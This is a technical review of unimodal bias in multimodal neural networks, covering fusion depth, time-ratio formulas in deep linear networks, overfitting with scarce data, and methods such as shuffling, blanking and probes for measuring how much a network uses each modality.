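Here k is ‖Σ_yxB‖/‖Σ_yxA‖, and the residual rate is the same as in two-layer networks. S = ‖Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹‖^(1 − L_f/L) is the combined size of the shared layers once the network has learned A. I is an integral that accounts for how the branches and the shared layers grow together in the first stage:

I = ∫₁^∞ x^(1 − L) [1 + (k + (1 − k)x^(L_f − 2))^(2/(2 − L_f))]^((L_f − L)/2) dx

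Dividing gives the time ratio:

t_B/t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yxA‖ − ‖Σ_yxB‖) u0^(L − L_f) / [(L_f − 2) × S × residual rate × I]

As in the two-layer network, the ratio rises with the gap between the correlations and falls with the residual rate. The new factor u0^(L − L_f) makes the ratio smaller with each additional shared layer.

With late fusion, L_f equals L, so u0^(L − L_f) and S are both 1, and I is 1/(L − 2), which cancels the factor L_f − 2. The formula therefore reduces to the two-layer formula at any depth, because extra layers slow both modalities equally.

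The table applies the formulas to the running example in a four-layer network. For fusion at layer 2, the formula for the wait uses ln(1/u0) instead of a power of u0.

| Fusion layer | Starting weights | A learned at | Further wait for B | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 7.0τ | 0.2τ | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.5τ | 0.8τ | 1.09 |
| 4 (late) | 0.1 | 12.5τ | 4.2τ | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 701τ | 0.4τ | 1.001 |
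| 3 | 0.01 | 950τ | 8.3τ | 1.01 |
| 4 (late) | 0.01 | 1,250τ | 417τ | 1.33 |

With starting weights of 0.01, sharing only the last layer shortens the wait from 417τ to 8.3τ. Predicted waits shorter than about τ are unreliable because the formula leaves out the time the weights take to settle.

Two errors in the paper could mislead anyone who applies it. It states that a larger k prolongs the unimodal phase, but under the definition of k above, a smaller k prolongs it. Its time ratio for fusion at layer 2 also contains a stray factor of L_f − 2, which would mean dividing by zero.

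### Why smaller starting weights seem to have opposite effects

The paper says that smaller starting weights can prolong the unimodal phase, and in its simulations of intermediate fusion, the time ratio falls as the weights shrink. Both statements are correct because the ratio measures the phase's length relative to t_A, which can fall even as the phase gets longer.

In the table's example with fusion at layer 3, reducing the starting weights from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the wait between learning A and learning B ten times as long, but it makes t_A a hundred times as long. The ratio therefore falls from 1.09 to 1.01. t_A increases more because all L layers have to grow from near zero before the network learns A, while only the L_f layers in B's branch still have to grow afterwards. In late fusion, L_f equals L, so the starting weights cancel out of the ratio.

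If the number of training steps is fixed, the relevant measure is the wait in steps. The ratio is more useful for deciding how much longer to train after the loss first drops.

### Two noisy digits

Zhang, Latham and Saxe tested the effect of fusion depth on nonlinear networks that classify a handwritten digit from two images. They added noise to image B in 60 per cent of examples, to image A in 20 per cent and to neither in the rest. To measure when a network learned each modality, they gave it a clean test image in one branch and a blank image in the other, and recorded when its accuracy reached 50 per cent. The networks learned image A, which was corrupted less often, before image B.

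The fully connected networks had five layers. The convolutional networks had six, but the researchers combined the modalities only at the five convolutional layers, so even the latest fusion point left one shared layer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the time ratio over five random starts.

| Fusion layer | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 ± 0.24 | 1.04 ± 0.03 |
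| 2 | 1.53 ± 0.40 | 1.10 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.90 ± 0.39 | 1.08 ± 0.03 |
| 4 | 3.38 ± 1.13 | 1.32 ± 0.16 |
| 5 | 6.38 ± 1.12 | 2.53 ± 0.45 |

The ratio rises most steeply at the last fusion points, as it does in the linear example. The agreement is only qualitative, because these networks used default starting weights, which are not close to zero. In the fully connected networks, one image lagged somewhat even with fusion at the first layer, where the linear theory for a single output predicts almost no delay.

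### A task on which early fusion can fail

Early fusion can also keep a network from learning a modality at all. Zhang, Latham and Saxe trained two-layer ReLU networks on the target

y = x_A + XOR(x_B)

where x_A is a single number and x_B is a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1. XOR depends on whether the two signs differ, so neither number in the pair has any correlation with the target on its own. A network has to combine them in its hidden units to extract anything useful from modality B.

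The late-fusion networks always learned the task, and their hidden units for B settled into the four directions that XOR needs. The early-fusion networks didn't consistently learn these directions. When x_A varied widely, their hidden units lined up with x_A early in training, and the networks could get stuck in a local minimum where they used only x_A. This can't happen in late fusion because the hidden units for B never receive x_A.

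The late-fusion networks had 100 hidden units in each branch, while the early-fusion networks had 100 in total. This difference is unlikely to explain the failures, since XOR needs only a few units.

The two experiments suggest that earlier fusion shortens the delay before the network learns the second modality, because the modalities can build on the same layers, while later fusion lets each branch extract features that need separate processing. The researchers offer this trade-off as a hypothesis and have no formula for the best fusion layer.

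### Fusion points compared on other data

Most other comparisons measure the accuracy of the finished network, so they test the trade-off but not the time ratio.

Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, paired images of digits with recordings of spoken digits and added noise to both. Fusion at the first layer was always at least as accurate as fusion just before the output layers. It also beat fusion at the second layer, except when the sound was much noisier than in training. The task is easy and needs little specialised processing, so the trade-off would favour early fusion.

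Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, compared fusion at the first and last layers of one transformer. The scores differed by less than half a point on film genres and on food photographs with text. On a set of hateful memes, first-layer fusion scored 70.2 and last-layer fusion 64.5. Pictures alone scored 56.3 on the memes and text alone 58.3, so much of the information probably lies in their combination. When 70 per cent of the test examples had no text, last-layer fusion scored higher on food (69.1 to 65.9) but not on memes.

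Whether early or late fusion works better can depend on the dataset, even when the modalities are the same. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) labels regions in drone images from colour and depth. On synthetic images, late fusion scored 68.4 and early fusion 63.5, but on real images late fusion scored 25.6 and early fusion 47.8. Depth alone scored 17.0 on the real images, so a poor depth branch may have lowered the late-fusion score.

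Speech recognition from sound and video seems to work best when the two are combined in the middle of the network. *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports the best results from fusion at a middle layer and limited gains from early or late fusion. *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (2021) proposed letting sound and picture exchange information only in later layers, on the grounds that much of their fine detail is redundant.

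These results fit the hypothesis, but almost any results would, because it doesn't predict which side of the trade-off will matter more on a given dataset. The choice of fusion layer may also matter less with suitable training. In *Exploring Missing Modality in Multimodal Egocentric Datasets* (2024), accuracy with a missing input depended much less on the fusion layer after training that prepared the network for missing inputs.

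### Transformers that mix modalities from the first layer

Some recent "encoder-free" language models take images as input without a separate image branch. They cut a picture into patches, pass each patch through one linear layer, and process patches and text together from the first layer of a transformer. These models learn to use much of the picture late in training, so the finding that linear networks with early fusion have no unimodal phase does not carry over to them.

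In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained encoder-free models alongside models with a pretrained image encoder. The loss on image-text data fell smoothly in the models with an encoder, but in the encoder-free models it fell slowly and then dropped sharply. In an encoder-free model with 8 billion parameters, the share of attention to the image at layer 12 rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it.

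Chen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that image patches get a learning signal only when the text attends to them, and at first the patches contain nothing useful. This resembles the stalled branch in a two-layer network, because the image's effect on the answer depends on attention multiplied by the content of the patches, and each factor learns slowly while the other is small. Combining the inputs at the first layer may therefore not prevent a delay if a later step can block one of them.

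Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much the loss rose when they replaced each picture with a plain grey one. On document images, an encoder-free model's loss fell by 0.83 between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens (pieces of text or image), but the picture never accounted for more than 0.11. On captions, overall colour and texture helped within the first billion tokens, while the arrangement of the picture still barely helped. The delay needn't be permanent, since public encoder-free models such as Gemma 4 12B gained 0.53 to 0.76 from the arrangement on documents, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for the study's own models.

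Researchers disagree about whether encoder-free models end up worse. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder. At 1.5 billion parameters, the encoder-free design averaged 47.6 per cent on questions about images after fine-tuning, and the design with an encoder averaged 46.8 per cent. They call the design with an encoder late fusion, but it is strictly intermediate fusion, because images and text share a whole transformer after the encoder. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "early" and "late" for the stage of training at which images are introduced, so its results don't apply to the choice of fusion layer.

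In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) also trained everything from scratch and found a clear advantage for the encoder. They argue that Shukor and colleagues may have set the encoder's learning rate too low, and that averaging the loss over text and image data hid the difference. They then moved the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters to different places in a 28-layer transformer, keeping total training compute equal.

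| Where the extra parameters are | Used by | Accuracy on image questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| No extra parameters (encoder-free) | – | 39.0 |
| Separate encoder before the shared layers | Image only | 44.4 |
| Layers 1–8 | Image only | 45.0 |
| Layers 1–8, as an added branch | Image and text | 42.3 |
| Every layer | Image only | 39.4 |
| Layers 21–28 | Image only | 35.1 |

Chen and colleagues predict from fitted curves that encoder-free models will match models with pretrained encoders at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Brown and colleagues trained models with up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, and the encoder-free models still did worse than models whose encoder was trained from scratch, in accuracy on image questions and in loss on captions of new images.

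The third row of the table is the most useful for choosing a design. Picture and text interact from the first layer, yet the model does as well as one with a separate encoder, so a modality can have its own parameters without late fusion. In the linear theory, giving a modality more layers of its own always means fusing later, because at a fixed depth each layer added to the branches is removed from the shared part. Brown and colleagues measured accuracy, not the order of learning, so it is still unknown whether this design also shortens the delay before the network learns the second modality.

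## Judging whether the delay will become permanent

With plenty of data and unlimited training, a linear network reaches the same solution regardless of which modality it learns first or where it combines them. When data are scarce, the delay can become permanent because the network may overfit the first modality, fitting the noise in its training examples, before it learns the second.

### Why the order doesn't matter with enough data

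A linear network with small random starting weights ends at

W = Σ_yx Σ⁻¹

which is the least-squares solution for both modalities together (multipliers of 1 and 3 in the running example). Σ_yx lists the input-output correlations of both, and Σ is the table of average products between all the inputs. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* assumes that no input is an exact combination of the others. Only one set of multipliers then has the lowest training error, and it depends only on averages over the data. The pause at the A-only saddle delays this solution but doesn't change it.

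Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee, as the classifier that Huang, Lin and colleagues analysed shows.

Even in a linear network, the lowest training error is useful only if the error on new data is also low. That is the case with many training examples, but with few, the averages in Σ_yx and Σ contain chance patterns, so the error on new data depends on when training stops.

### Seventy examples instead of 700

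Zhang, Latham and Saxe tested this with two uncorrelated modalities of 50 components each. The components had a variance of 3 in one modality and 1 in the other. The target was a tenth of the sum of all 100 components, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A linear network has one effective parameter per input component, however many hidden units it contains, so 700 training examples were ample for these 100 parameters and 70 were too few.

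The high-variance modality has an input-output correlation of 2.1, compared with 0.7 for the other modality, so the network learns it first. It also predicts the target better, accounting for 1.5 of the target's variance of 2.25, compared with 0.5 for the other. The problem that follows can therefore occur without a superficial preference.

With 700 examples, the error on new data fell along with the training loss, and both early and late fusion ended up better than any network using one modality. With 70 examples, the early-fusion network learned both modalities during a single drop in training loss, and its error on new data rose only afterwards. Stopping training when that error was lowest gave a network that used both modalities and beat a single-modality network.

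The late-fusion network had no such stopping point. After it learned the high-variance modality, its training loss levelled off while its error on new data rose. Stopping when that error was lowest left the other modality unlearned, but training until the network had learned both overfitted the first, which can make the network worse than one trained on a single modality.

A standard result for least squares shows how severe the overfitting can get. Suppose a model with p weights is fitted to n examples with normally distributed inputs, and even the best such model would leave an error of s². On average,

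training error = s²(1 − p/n)

error on new data = s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

For the high-variance modality alone, s² is 0.75, which is the noise plus the other modality's share. For both modalities, it is 0.25.

| Training examples | Modalities fitted | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | High-variance only | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 700 | Both | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 70 | High-variance only | 0.21 | 2.72 |

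An error of 2.72 is worse than the 2.25 that would result from predicting zero every time. The network's error approaches 2.72 only if the unimodal phase is long enough for the network to fit the first modality completely. Training error can't be used to detect this problem, because it is 0.21 for both the good network with two modalities and the bad network with one.

When the first branch overfits, it also leaves less for the second branch to learn from. If the first branch fits 50 weights to 70 examples, it also fits, on average, five sevenths of the second modality's contribution to the training targets, even though the modalities are unrelated.

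### Sound and picture on Kinetics

Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting for the poor results of their joint networks. They trained the networks on human-action videos from Kinetics, a dataset with about 240,000 training videos in 400 classes, and combined the modalities by late fusion. All four combinations, including picture with sound, were less accurate on held-out validation videos than a network using only the best modality in the combination.

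| Input | Training accuracy, % | Validation accuracy, % | Overfitting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85.9 | 19.7 | 3.4 |
| Picture | 90.0 | 72.6 | 0.24 |
| Optical flow | 75.1 | 62.1 | 0.21 |
| Sound and picture | 95.6 | 71.4 | 0.34 |
| Sound and optical flow | 83.2 | 58.3 | 0.43 |
| Picture and optical flow | 91.9 | 71.3 | 0.29 |
| All three | 96.5 | 70.0 | 0.38 |

The last column is a rough version of their overfitting-to-generalisation ratio. They define overfitting, O, as the validation loss minus the training loss. Between an earlier and a later point in training, the ratio is

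OGR = |change in O| / |change in validation loss|

Suppose the training loss falls from 1.9 to 1.3 while the validation loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8. The gap between them grows by 0.4 and the validation loss improves by 0.2, so the ratio is 2. The table uses accuracy instead of loss, which Wang and colleagues found equally effective. It treats accuracy at the start of training as zero.

The ratio can mislead if read alone. A network that has barely started training can have a low ratio, and because the ratio uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the validation loss went down or up. Wang and colleagues used the ratio to set the weights in a training method called Gradient-Blending.

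They also tried the usual remedies on sound and picture, and few of them helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, reached 72.9 per cent, and fusion at a middle layer reached 72.8, both barely above the 72.6 for the picture alone. Training the branches separately first did worse than the picture alone, at 71.7, as did two designs that used one modality to reweight the features of the other.

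To test early stopping, they cut each epoch (a pass through the training data) to 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its usual length. The network overfitted less but learned too little from the picture. The 75 per cent schedule was the best of the three but still did worse than full training. This looks like the dilemma in the 70-example experiment, although shortening every epoch is not quite the same as stopping at the best validation score.

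Joint training can do better than training on one modality. On a smaller set of videos labelled by sound event, sound and picture together had a mean average precision of 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for the picture alone.

### Different rates of overfitting or different times of learning

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to modalities overfitting at different rates, while Zhang, Latham and Saxe attribute it to modalities being learned at different times. In both accounts, the best time to stop training differs between modalities.

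Differences in how fast modalities overfit can explain why a joint network does badly even if it learns both at once. On Kinetics, a network learns all the sound patterns that hold for new videos long before it has memorised all the training examples. But this account doesn't explain why one modality overfits faster, and measuring the rates requires trial training runs.

A difference in learning times can explain why two modalities that overfit equally fast still cause trouble if the network starts learning one later. One can estimate from the data which modality the network will learn first and how long the other will be delayed. The theory also explains why the fusion layer matters. However, it assumes small initial weights and ordinary gradient descent, and the ratio of learning times doesn't predict how much damage the overfitting will do.

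The optimiser comparison on Kinetics suggests that saddle points are not the whole explanation there. Adam removes the plateau in the two-input example, but on Kinetics the picture-only network beat the joint network by more with Adam (69.3 per cent to 66.4) than with stochastic gradient descent (a gap of 1.2 points). The gap was also larger with AdaGrad, a related optimiser (68.9 to 65.2). The Kinetics learning curves are for separate sound, picture and joint networks, so they don't show when each branch learned within the joint one.

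Testing each branch at the checkpoint with the best validation score shows which account fits a particular network. If one branch is near chance but its modality does well when trained alone, the problem is timing. If both branches have learned but one has a much larger gap between training and validation performance, the problem is overfitting. In either case, stopping the branches at different times may help. *MILES* (2025) describes one such method, Modality-Specific Early Stopping.

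### Whether more training helps

If a modality is only late, the network should learn it with more training. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, using the emotion clips of CREMA-D. The video branch scored 35.14 per cent after 50 epochs of joint training and 35.36 per cent after 100. When they slowed the audio branch early in training, the video branch reached 49.65 per cent in 50 epochs. The network could therefore have learned more from the video, but doubling the training time produced almost none of that improvement.

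The evidence from CMU-MOSI, a dataset of opinion videos, is harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* shows that the text loss drops quickly while the audio and video losses stay nearly flat. With text and video as inputs, accuracy was 74.35 per cent with early stopping and 72.68 per cent after 100 epochs. The paper attributes this to a unimodal bias that overfitting has made permanent. However, training the branches separately before combining them raised accuracy only to 75.72 per cent, so the video may add little useful information beyond the text.

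### Critical learning periods

In biology, a critical learning period is a time early in life when a temporary sensory problem does permanent damage. For example, kittens with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto looked for the same effect in networks with two inputs in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022). They then studied simpler networks in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023). The table summarises both papers.

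| Network | Temporary deficit | Duration | Result after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network with a branch for each half of a picture | Right half blurred to 8 × 8 pixels | Varied, then 180 normal epochs | With a long deficit, the final features depended only on the left half; accuracy fell less sharply |
| The same | Halves taken from different pictures | Varied | Each feature depended on one half or the other; accuracy fell slightly |
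| Transformer with two frames from a video | Frames taken from different videos | 20 of 120 epochs | Accuracy up to 20 per cent lower |
| Four-layer linear network with two branches | No learning in one branch | Epochs 0 to 150 | Same predictions, but all from the other branch |
| The same | No learning in one branch | Epochs 750 to 900 | Both branches contributed equally |

The linear result looks permanent because both branches received the same input, which left the blocked branch with nothing new to contribute. In another test, the researchers blocked one branch for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from the other. The blocked branch then learned exactly that feature. Like the earlier result for correlated inputs, this shows that a late branch can still learn whatever the first one cannot supply.

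The linear study also shows how scarce data can make early damage last. A three-layer network learned to fill in the hidden entries of a 100 × 100 table of numbers from the visible ones. It trained first on a table with a more complicated pattern, then on one with a simpler pattern. A long first stage permanently raised the error on the hidden entries when 2,000 entries were visible, but the network recovered fully with 3,000 or 4,000. With too few visible entries, many solutions fit, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started, whereas enough entries leave only one good solution.

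Nonlinear networks may be less able to recover, because, as Kleinman and colleagues argue, they cannot unlearn a poor early solution, unlike linear networks. Deeper networks also suffered more from the blurred input. But Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found that much of the damage in ordinary image networks came from a low learning rate. Pawlak trained networks on degraded pictures, then on clean ones for 160 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent each epoch, so after 140 epochs of degraded pictures it was about 0.0014. Resetting it to 0.1 when the clean pictures began almost closed the accuracy gap.

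Kleinman and colleagues found similar damage with a constant learning rate of 0.0005, so a shrinking rate can't be the only cause. However, 0.0005 is itself low. Pawlak's networks had a single input, so a higher learning rate might not revive a neglected branch in a multimodal network, but trying it takes little effort.

The branch for a late modality, stuck near a saddle, has learned almost nothing, whereas a branch trained on blurred images spent the deficit learning features for those images. Pawlak cites earlier experiments in which training on pure noise did less harm than training on degraded images. A delayed branch may therefore recover more easily than the blurring experiments suggest.

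### Signs to watch for during training

You need to record each modality's training and validation accuracy separately every few epochs. You can do this by blanking the other input, as in the noisy-digit experiment, or by training a small classifier on each branch's features. You also need a separate network trained on each modality alone, to show the accuracy it can reach.

| Second modality in the joint network | Other evidence | Likely explanation |
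|---|---|---|
| Near chance on training and validation data | Does well alone; joint training error still high | Delayed; keep training |
| Near chance on both | Does well alone; joint training error near zero | Probably permanent, because little error is left to learn from |
| Near chance on both | Near chance alone | Little useful information, or a branch that can't extract it |
| Rising on training data only | Large gap between training and validation when trained alone | Memorising, like the sound on Kinetics |
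| Rising on both | First modality's validation accuracy falling | No single stopping time suits both |

During a plateau, the most useful curve to watch is the first modality's validation curve. If it peaks before the second modality starts to improve, ordinary early stopping will save a network that uses only one modality. Saving some later checkpoints as well lets you compare them with the early-stopped one.

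Gradient size is a less reliable sign. Huang, Wei and colleagues average the squared length of each branch's gradient over the training examples and use a rapid rise in this average to identify the period when the branch is learning fastest. On CREMA-D, the average rose steeply for audio and stayed much lower for video. But a small gradient can mean either that a branch has finished learning or that it is stuck near zero, and every gradient shrinks once the network fits its training examples.

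*Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts a branch's features into as many clusters as there are classes and calculates purity, the share of examples that belong to the most common class in their cluster. A much higher purity on training data than on validation data suggests that the branch is well trained or overtrained. A small gap is ambiguous, because a branch that has learned nothing has low purity on both.

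They also show why the single-modality comparison matters. When they added heavy noise to the sound in CREMA-D, every existing balancing method they tested did worse than plain joint training. Those methods treated the sound as undertrained and pushed the network to learn more from it, although there was little more to learn.

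## Measuring how much a trained network uses each modality

Two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on each modality. Researchers measure this dependence by comparing separately trained models, by altering one input to the trained network, or by testing the features inside each branch. These methods measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same network.

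### What single-modality baselines show

At minimum, the comparison requires a joint model and a model trained on each modality alone, all with the same branches. *Confidence Falls Short* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) reports the accuracies of these models on several datasets, including the three below.

| Dataset | One modality alone, % | The other alone, % | Joint training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | Sound, 54.12 | Video, 55.62 | 64.55 |
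| CREMA-D (emotions) | Sound, 63.17 | Video, 45.83 | 63.61 |
| Twitter (emotions) | Image, 58.63 | Text, 73.67 | 70.11 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, the joint network beats both single-modality models by about nine points, so it almost certainly uses both inputs. On the Twitter data, it does worse than a text-only model, so joint training lost something the text could provide. The comparison doesn't show whether the text branch learned less or the image branch added errors.

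A small gain from adding a modality doesn't show that the modality is useless, because the joint network may have failed to learn it. On CREMA-D, adding video gains only 0.44 points, but the same paper lists training methods that exceed 85 per cent with the same two inputs. The ranking of the modalities also depends on the metric. By mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the examples for each class, video leads sound on CREMA-D by 68.61 to 58.79.

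A gain also doesn't prove that the network combines its inputs, for instance by checking a caption against a picture. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test called EMAP, which replaces a model's predictions with the closest ones that can be made by just adding separate scores for the image and the text. On seven image-and-text tasks, the replacement often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, even when the original model had outperformed simpler ones.

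*MSCR* (2026) groups the CREMA-D clips by which single-modality models classified them correctly, then counts how often the joint model was right in each group. If the joint model fails on many clips that the video-only model gets right, it is probably neglecting the video.

### The greedy learner hypothesis

Wu and colleagues call a training process greedy if it produces networks that rely on only one modality. They hypothesize that joint training is greedy when the loss is the sum of a separate loss for each branch, and that the network relies on the modality it learns from fastest.

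The test uses networks with intermediate fusion. At several layers, a fusion module averages the features in each modality's branch into a short list of numbers, combines the two lists and uses the result to rescale the features in both branches. Each branch makes its own prediction, which can depend on the other modality through the fusion modules.

To block this route, they replace the other branch's list with its average over the training set in every module. The branch then gets the same outside information for every example and has to predict from its own modality. For a network that receives colour video (RGB) and depth video, the conditional utilisation rate of depth is

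u(depth | RGB) = (accuracy of the RGB branch with depth − its accuracy without depth) / its accuracy with depth

Swapping the two modalities gives the rate for RGB. In one network trained to recognise 25 hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth given RGB and 0.01 for RGB given depth. If both branches had been 80 per cent accurate, cutting off depth would have lowered the RGB branch to about 30 per cent, and cutting off RGB would have lowered the depth branch to about 79 per cent.

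Wu and colleagues' conclusion that this network relies solely on depth is slightly too strong, because 30 per cent would still be far above the 4 per cent expected from guessing. The RGB branch would have learned something, though almost nothing that improved the depth branch's answers.

This network was also an extreme case. Its two rates differed by 0.62, while the average difference over many gesture networks, with varied learning rates and starting weights, was about 0.4. The average was about 0.3 for digits shown in colour and in grey, and 0.1 for front and rear views of objects. In a control where both branches received the same input, the differences were spread evenly around zero. An average well away from zero therefore reflects a difference between the modalities, whereas the gap in a single network could be due to its random starting weights.

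### Learning speed during training

The utilisation rate requires test accuracies, so it suits finished networks better than networks in training. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues track how fast each group of weights changes relative to its size. At each training step, they calculate

μ = ‖gradient‖² / ‖weights‖²

The conditional learning speed of depth given RGB is then

s(depth | RGB) = log(Σμ for the fusion weights feeding the RGB branch / Σμ for the RGB branch's own weights)

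where the sums run over all steps so far. Across training runs, the differences in speed had much the same distribution as the differences in utilisation rate. Both also grew when a stronger penalty on the size of the weights pushed more of them to zero. This makes the speed a plausible proxy, and Wu and colleagues use it to adjust training.

Learning speed still doesn't measure how much the network uses a modality. In the running example, y = x_A + 3x_B, μ for branch A equals E_A², the squared correlation between x_A and the remaining error. However small the weights are, μ starts at 16 for A and 9 for B. During the unimodal phase, it is close to 0 for A and still 9 for B, although B contributes almost nothing to the predictions.

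### Blanking an input

A more direct test is to set one input to zero and measure how much accuracy falls. *Malformer* (2026) describes a malware detector that represents each program as an image, a text, a graph and a sound. Removing the sound lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points, and removing the text by 1.9.

The image was harder to remove. An all-zero or all-one image heavily skewed the predictions, presumably because the network processed it as an unusual program rather than a missing input. Zeroing the image branch's output worked better because the network had learned to handle that during training.

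Replacing an input with its average avoids some of this distortion. Suppose x_A in the running example averaged 20 instead of 0, and the trained network had a constant term to compensate. Setting x_A to zero would raise the squared error by 404, of which 400 comes from the shift in the average. Setting it to 20 would raise the error by 4.

An average image may look unlike any real picture, so trying more than one kind of blank is useful. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compared zeros with a learned "no image" vector in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. The two gave similar results in the paper's method for reducing hallucinations, so zeros were probably a reasonable blank for that model.

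### Shuffling an input across examples

Shuffling keeps each input realistic by taking it from another test example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, define a modality's score as

P = (normal accuracy − accuracy with that modality shuffled) / Z

Z is either the normal accuracy, which suits comparisons between models, or the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which suits comparisons between tasks. Results are averaged over five random replacements for each example.

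Shuffling the pictures lowered LXMERT's accuracy on VQA v2 from 68.97 to 36.46 per cent, and shuffling the questions lowered it to 27.41 per cent, so the model clearly used both. CSS, then the most accurate model on VQA-CP, made little use of the pictures on yes-or-no questions. Shuffling them lowered its accuracy on those questions only from 83.11 to 82.52 per cent.

VQA-CP's changed answers were meant to prevent this kind of success, but CSS generated extra training examples that evened out the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Gat and colleagues trained an older model, LMH, with the rebalanced answers but the original pictures and questions. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.23 to 57.54 per cent, close to CSS's 57.89, so most of CSS's advantage had come from the new balance of answers.

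In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) refined the test by shuffling only among examples with the same correct answer. They tried it on SNLI, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. They treated the two sentences as separate modalities. When the hypothesis was swapped for one from another pair with the same answer, an early-fusion network lost 42 per cent of its accuracy, so it was comparing the sentences. The late-fusion network lost only 7 per cent, which suggests that it mostly relied on the hypothesis alone.

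Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *SIGMA* (2026), which estimates the severity of depression from interviews, avoids this problem by shuffling one input among 56 participants and counting how many predicted scores change.

### How correlated inputs distort these tests

Shuffling a modality that is correlated with another creates combinations that were not in the training data, such as a picture of a beach with the sound of an office. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the result can depend on how the model behaves far from its training data. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that an input with no effect of its own can appear important if it is correlated with a useful one, even with unlimited test data.

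The running example shows another problem. The table gives the rise in squared error for the fully trained network, with multipliers of 1 and 3. The last column gives the error after fitting a new model without one of the inputs.

| Correlation between inputs | Blanking A or B | Shuffling A or B | Refitting without A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 9 | 8 or 18 | 4 or 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 or 9 | 8 or 18 | 3 or 6.75 |
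| 0.9 | 4 or 9 | 8 or 18 | 0.76 or 1.71 |

Blanking and shuffling each give the same result at every correlation because the network's multipliers do not change. They correctly measure how much this network relies on each input, but not how much worse a new network would do without it. *Lluna* (2026), a system for making predictions with missing inputs, makes the same distinction for its own measurements. Shuffling only the part of x_B that x_A cannot predict would reduce the rise at a correlation of 0.9 from 18 to 3.42, which is twice the refitting figure, as in the uncorrelated case.

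In classification, correlated inputs can also hide a network's reliance on each of them. Suppose either of two inputs is enough to tell two equally common classes apart, and the network adds the class scores it computes from each. Blanking either input alone leaves accuracy at 100 per cent, although the network uses both, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent only when both are blank.

Hu and colleagues handle this with the Shapley value, which averages what a modality adds when the other is present and when it is absent. In this example, each modality adds 0 points when the other is present and 50 when it is absent, so each gets 25. Their cooperation score is the accuracy with both modalities, minus the accuracy with each one alone, plus the accuracy with neither. Here it is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50, and the negative sign indicates that the modalities overlap.

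*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of information. Unique information comes from only one modality, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information exists only in the combination. An accuracy drop mixes these together. However, the paper's contribution score divides each modality's unique information by the total unique information, so it is undefined for a task like XOR, where all the information is synergistic.

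### Linear probes and the utilisation gap

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one branch's frozen features. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, attach one to each branch during joint training. Every 20 steps, they train the probes on half of a batch, test them on the other half and update a running average of each probe's accuracy. The utilisation gap is the highest of these averages minus the lowest. The table gives its value at the end of ordinary joint training, over five random starts.

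| Dataset | Inputs | Utilisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Sound, video | 0.268 ± 0.029 |
| CMU-MOSI | Text, sound, video | 0.222 ± 0.047 |
| CH-SIMS | Text, sound, video | 0.178 ± 0.086 |
| Twitter15 | Text, image | 0.150 ± 0.096 |
| Sarcasm | Text, image | 0.076 ± 0.008 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Sound, video | 0.038 ± 0.013 |
| AVE (audio-visual events) | Sound, video | 0.017 ± 0.009 |

The gap changes during training and between runs. On CREMA-D it fell from 0.473 after 25 epochs to 0.313 after 75, and ended at 0.268. On Twitter15 the final value ranged from 0.019 to 0.260, depending on the random start. The gap also depends on how the probes are trained. When Vo and colleagues trained new probes for 50 epochs on saved CREMA-D networks, the sound probe scored 58.66 per cent and the video probe 46.13, a gap of only 12.5 points.

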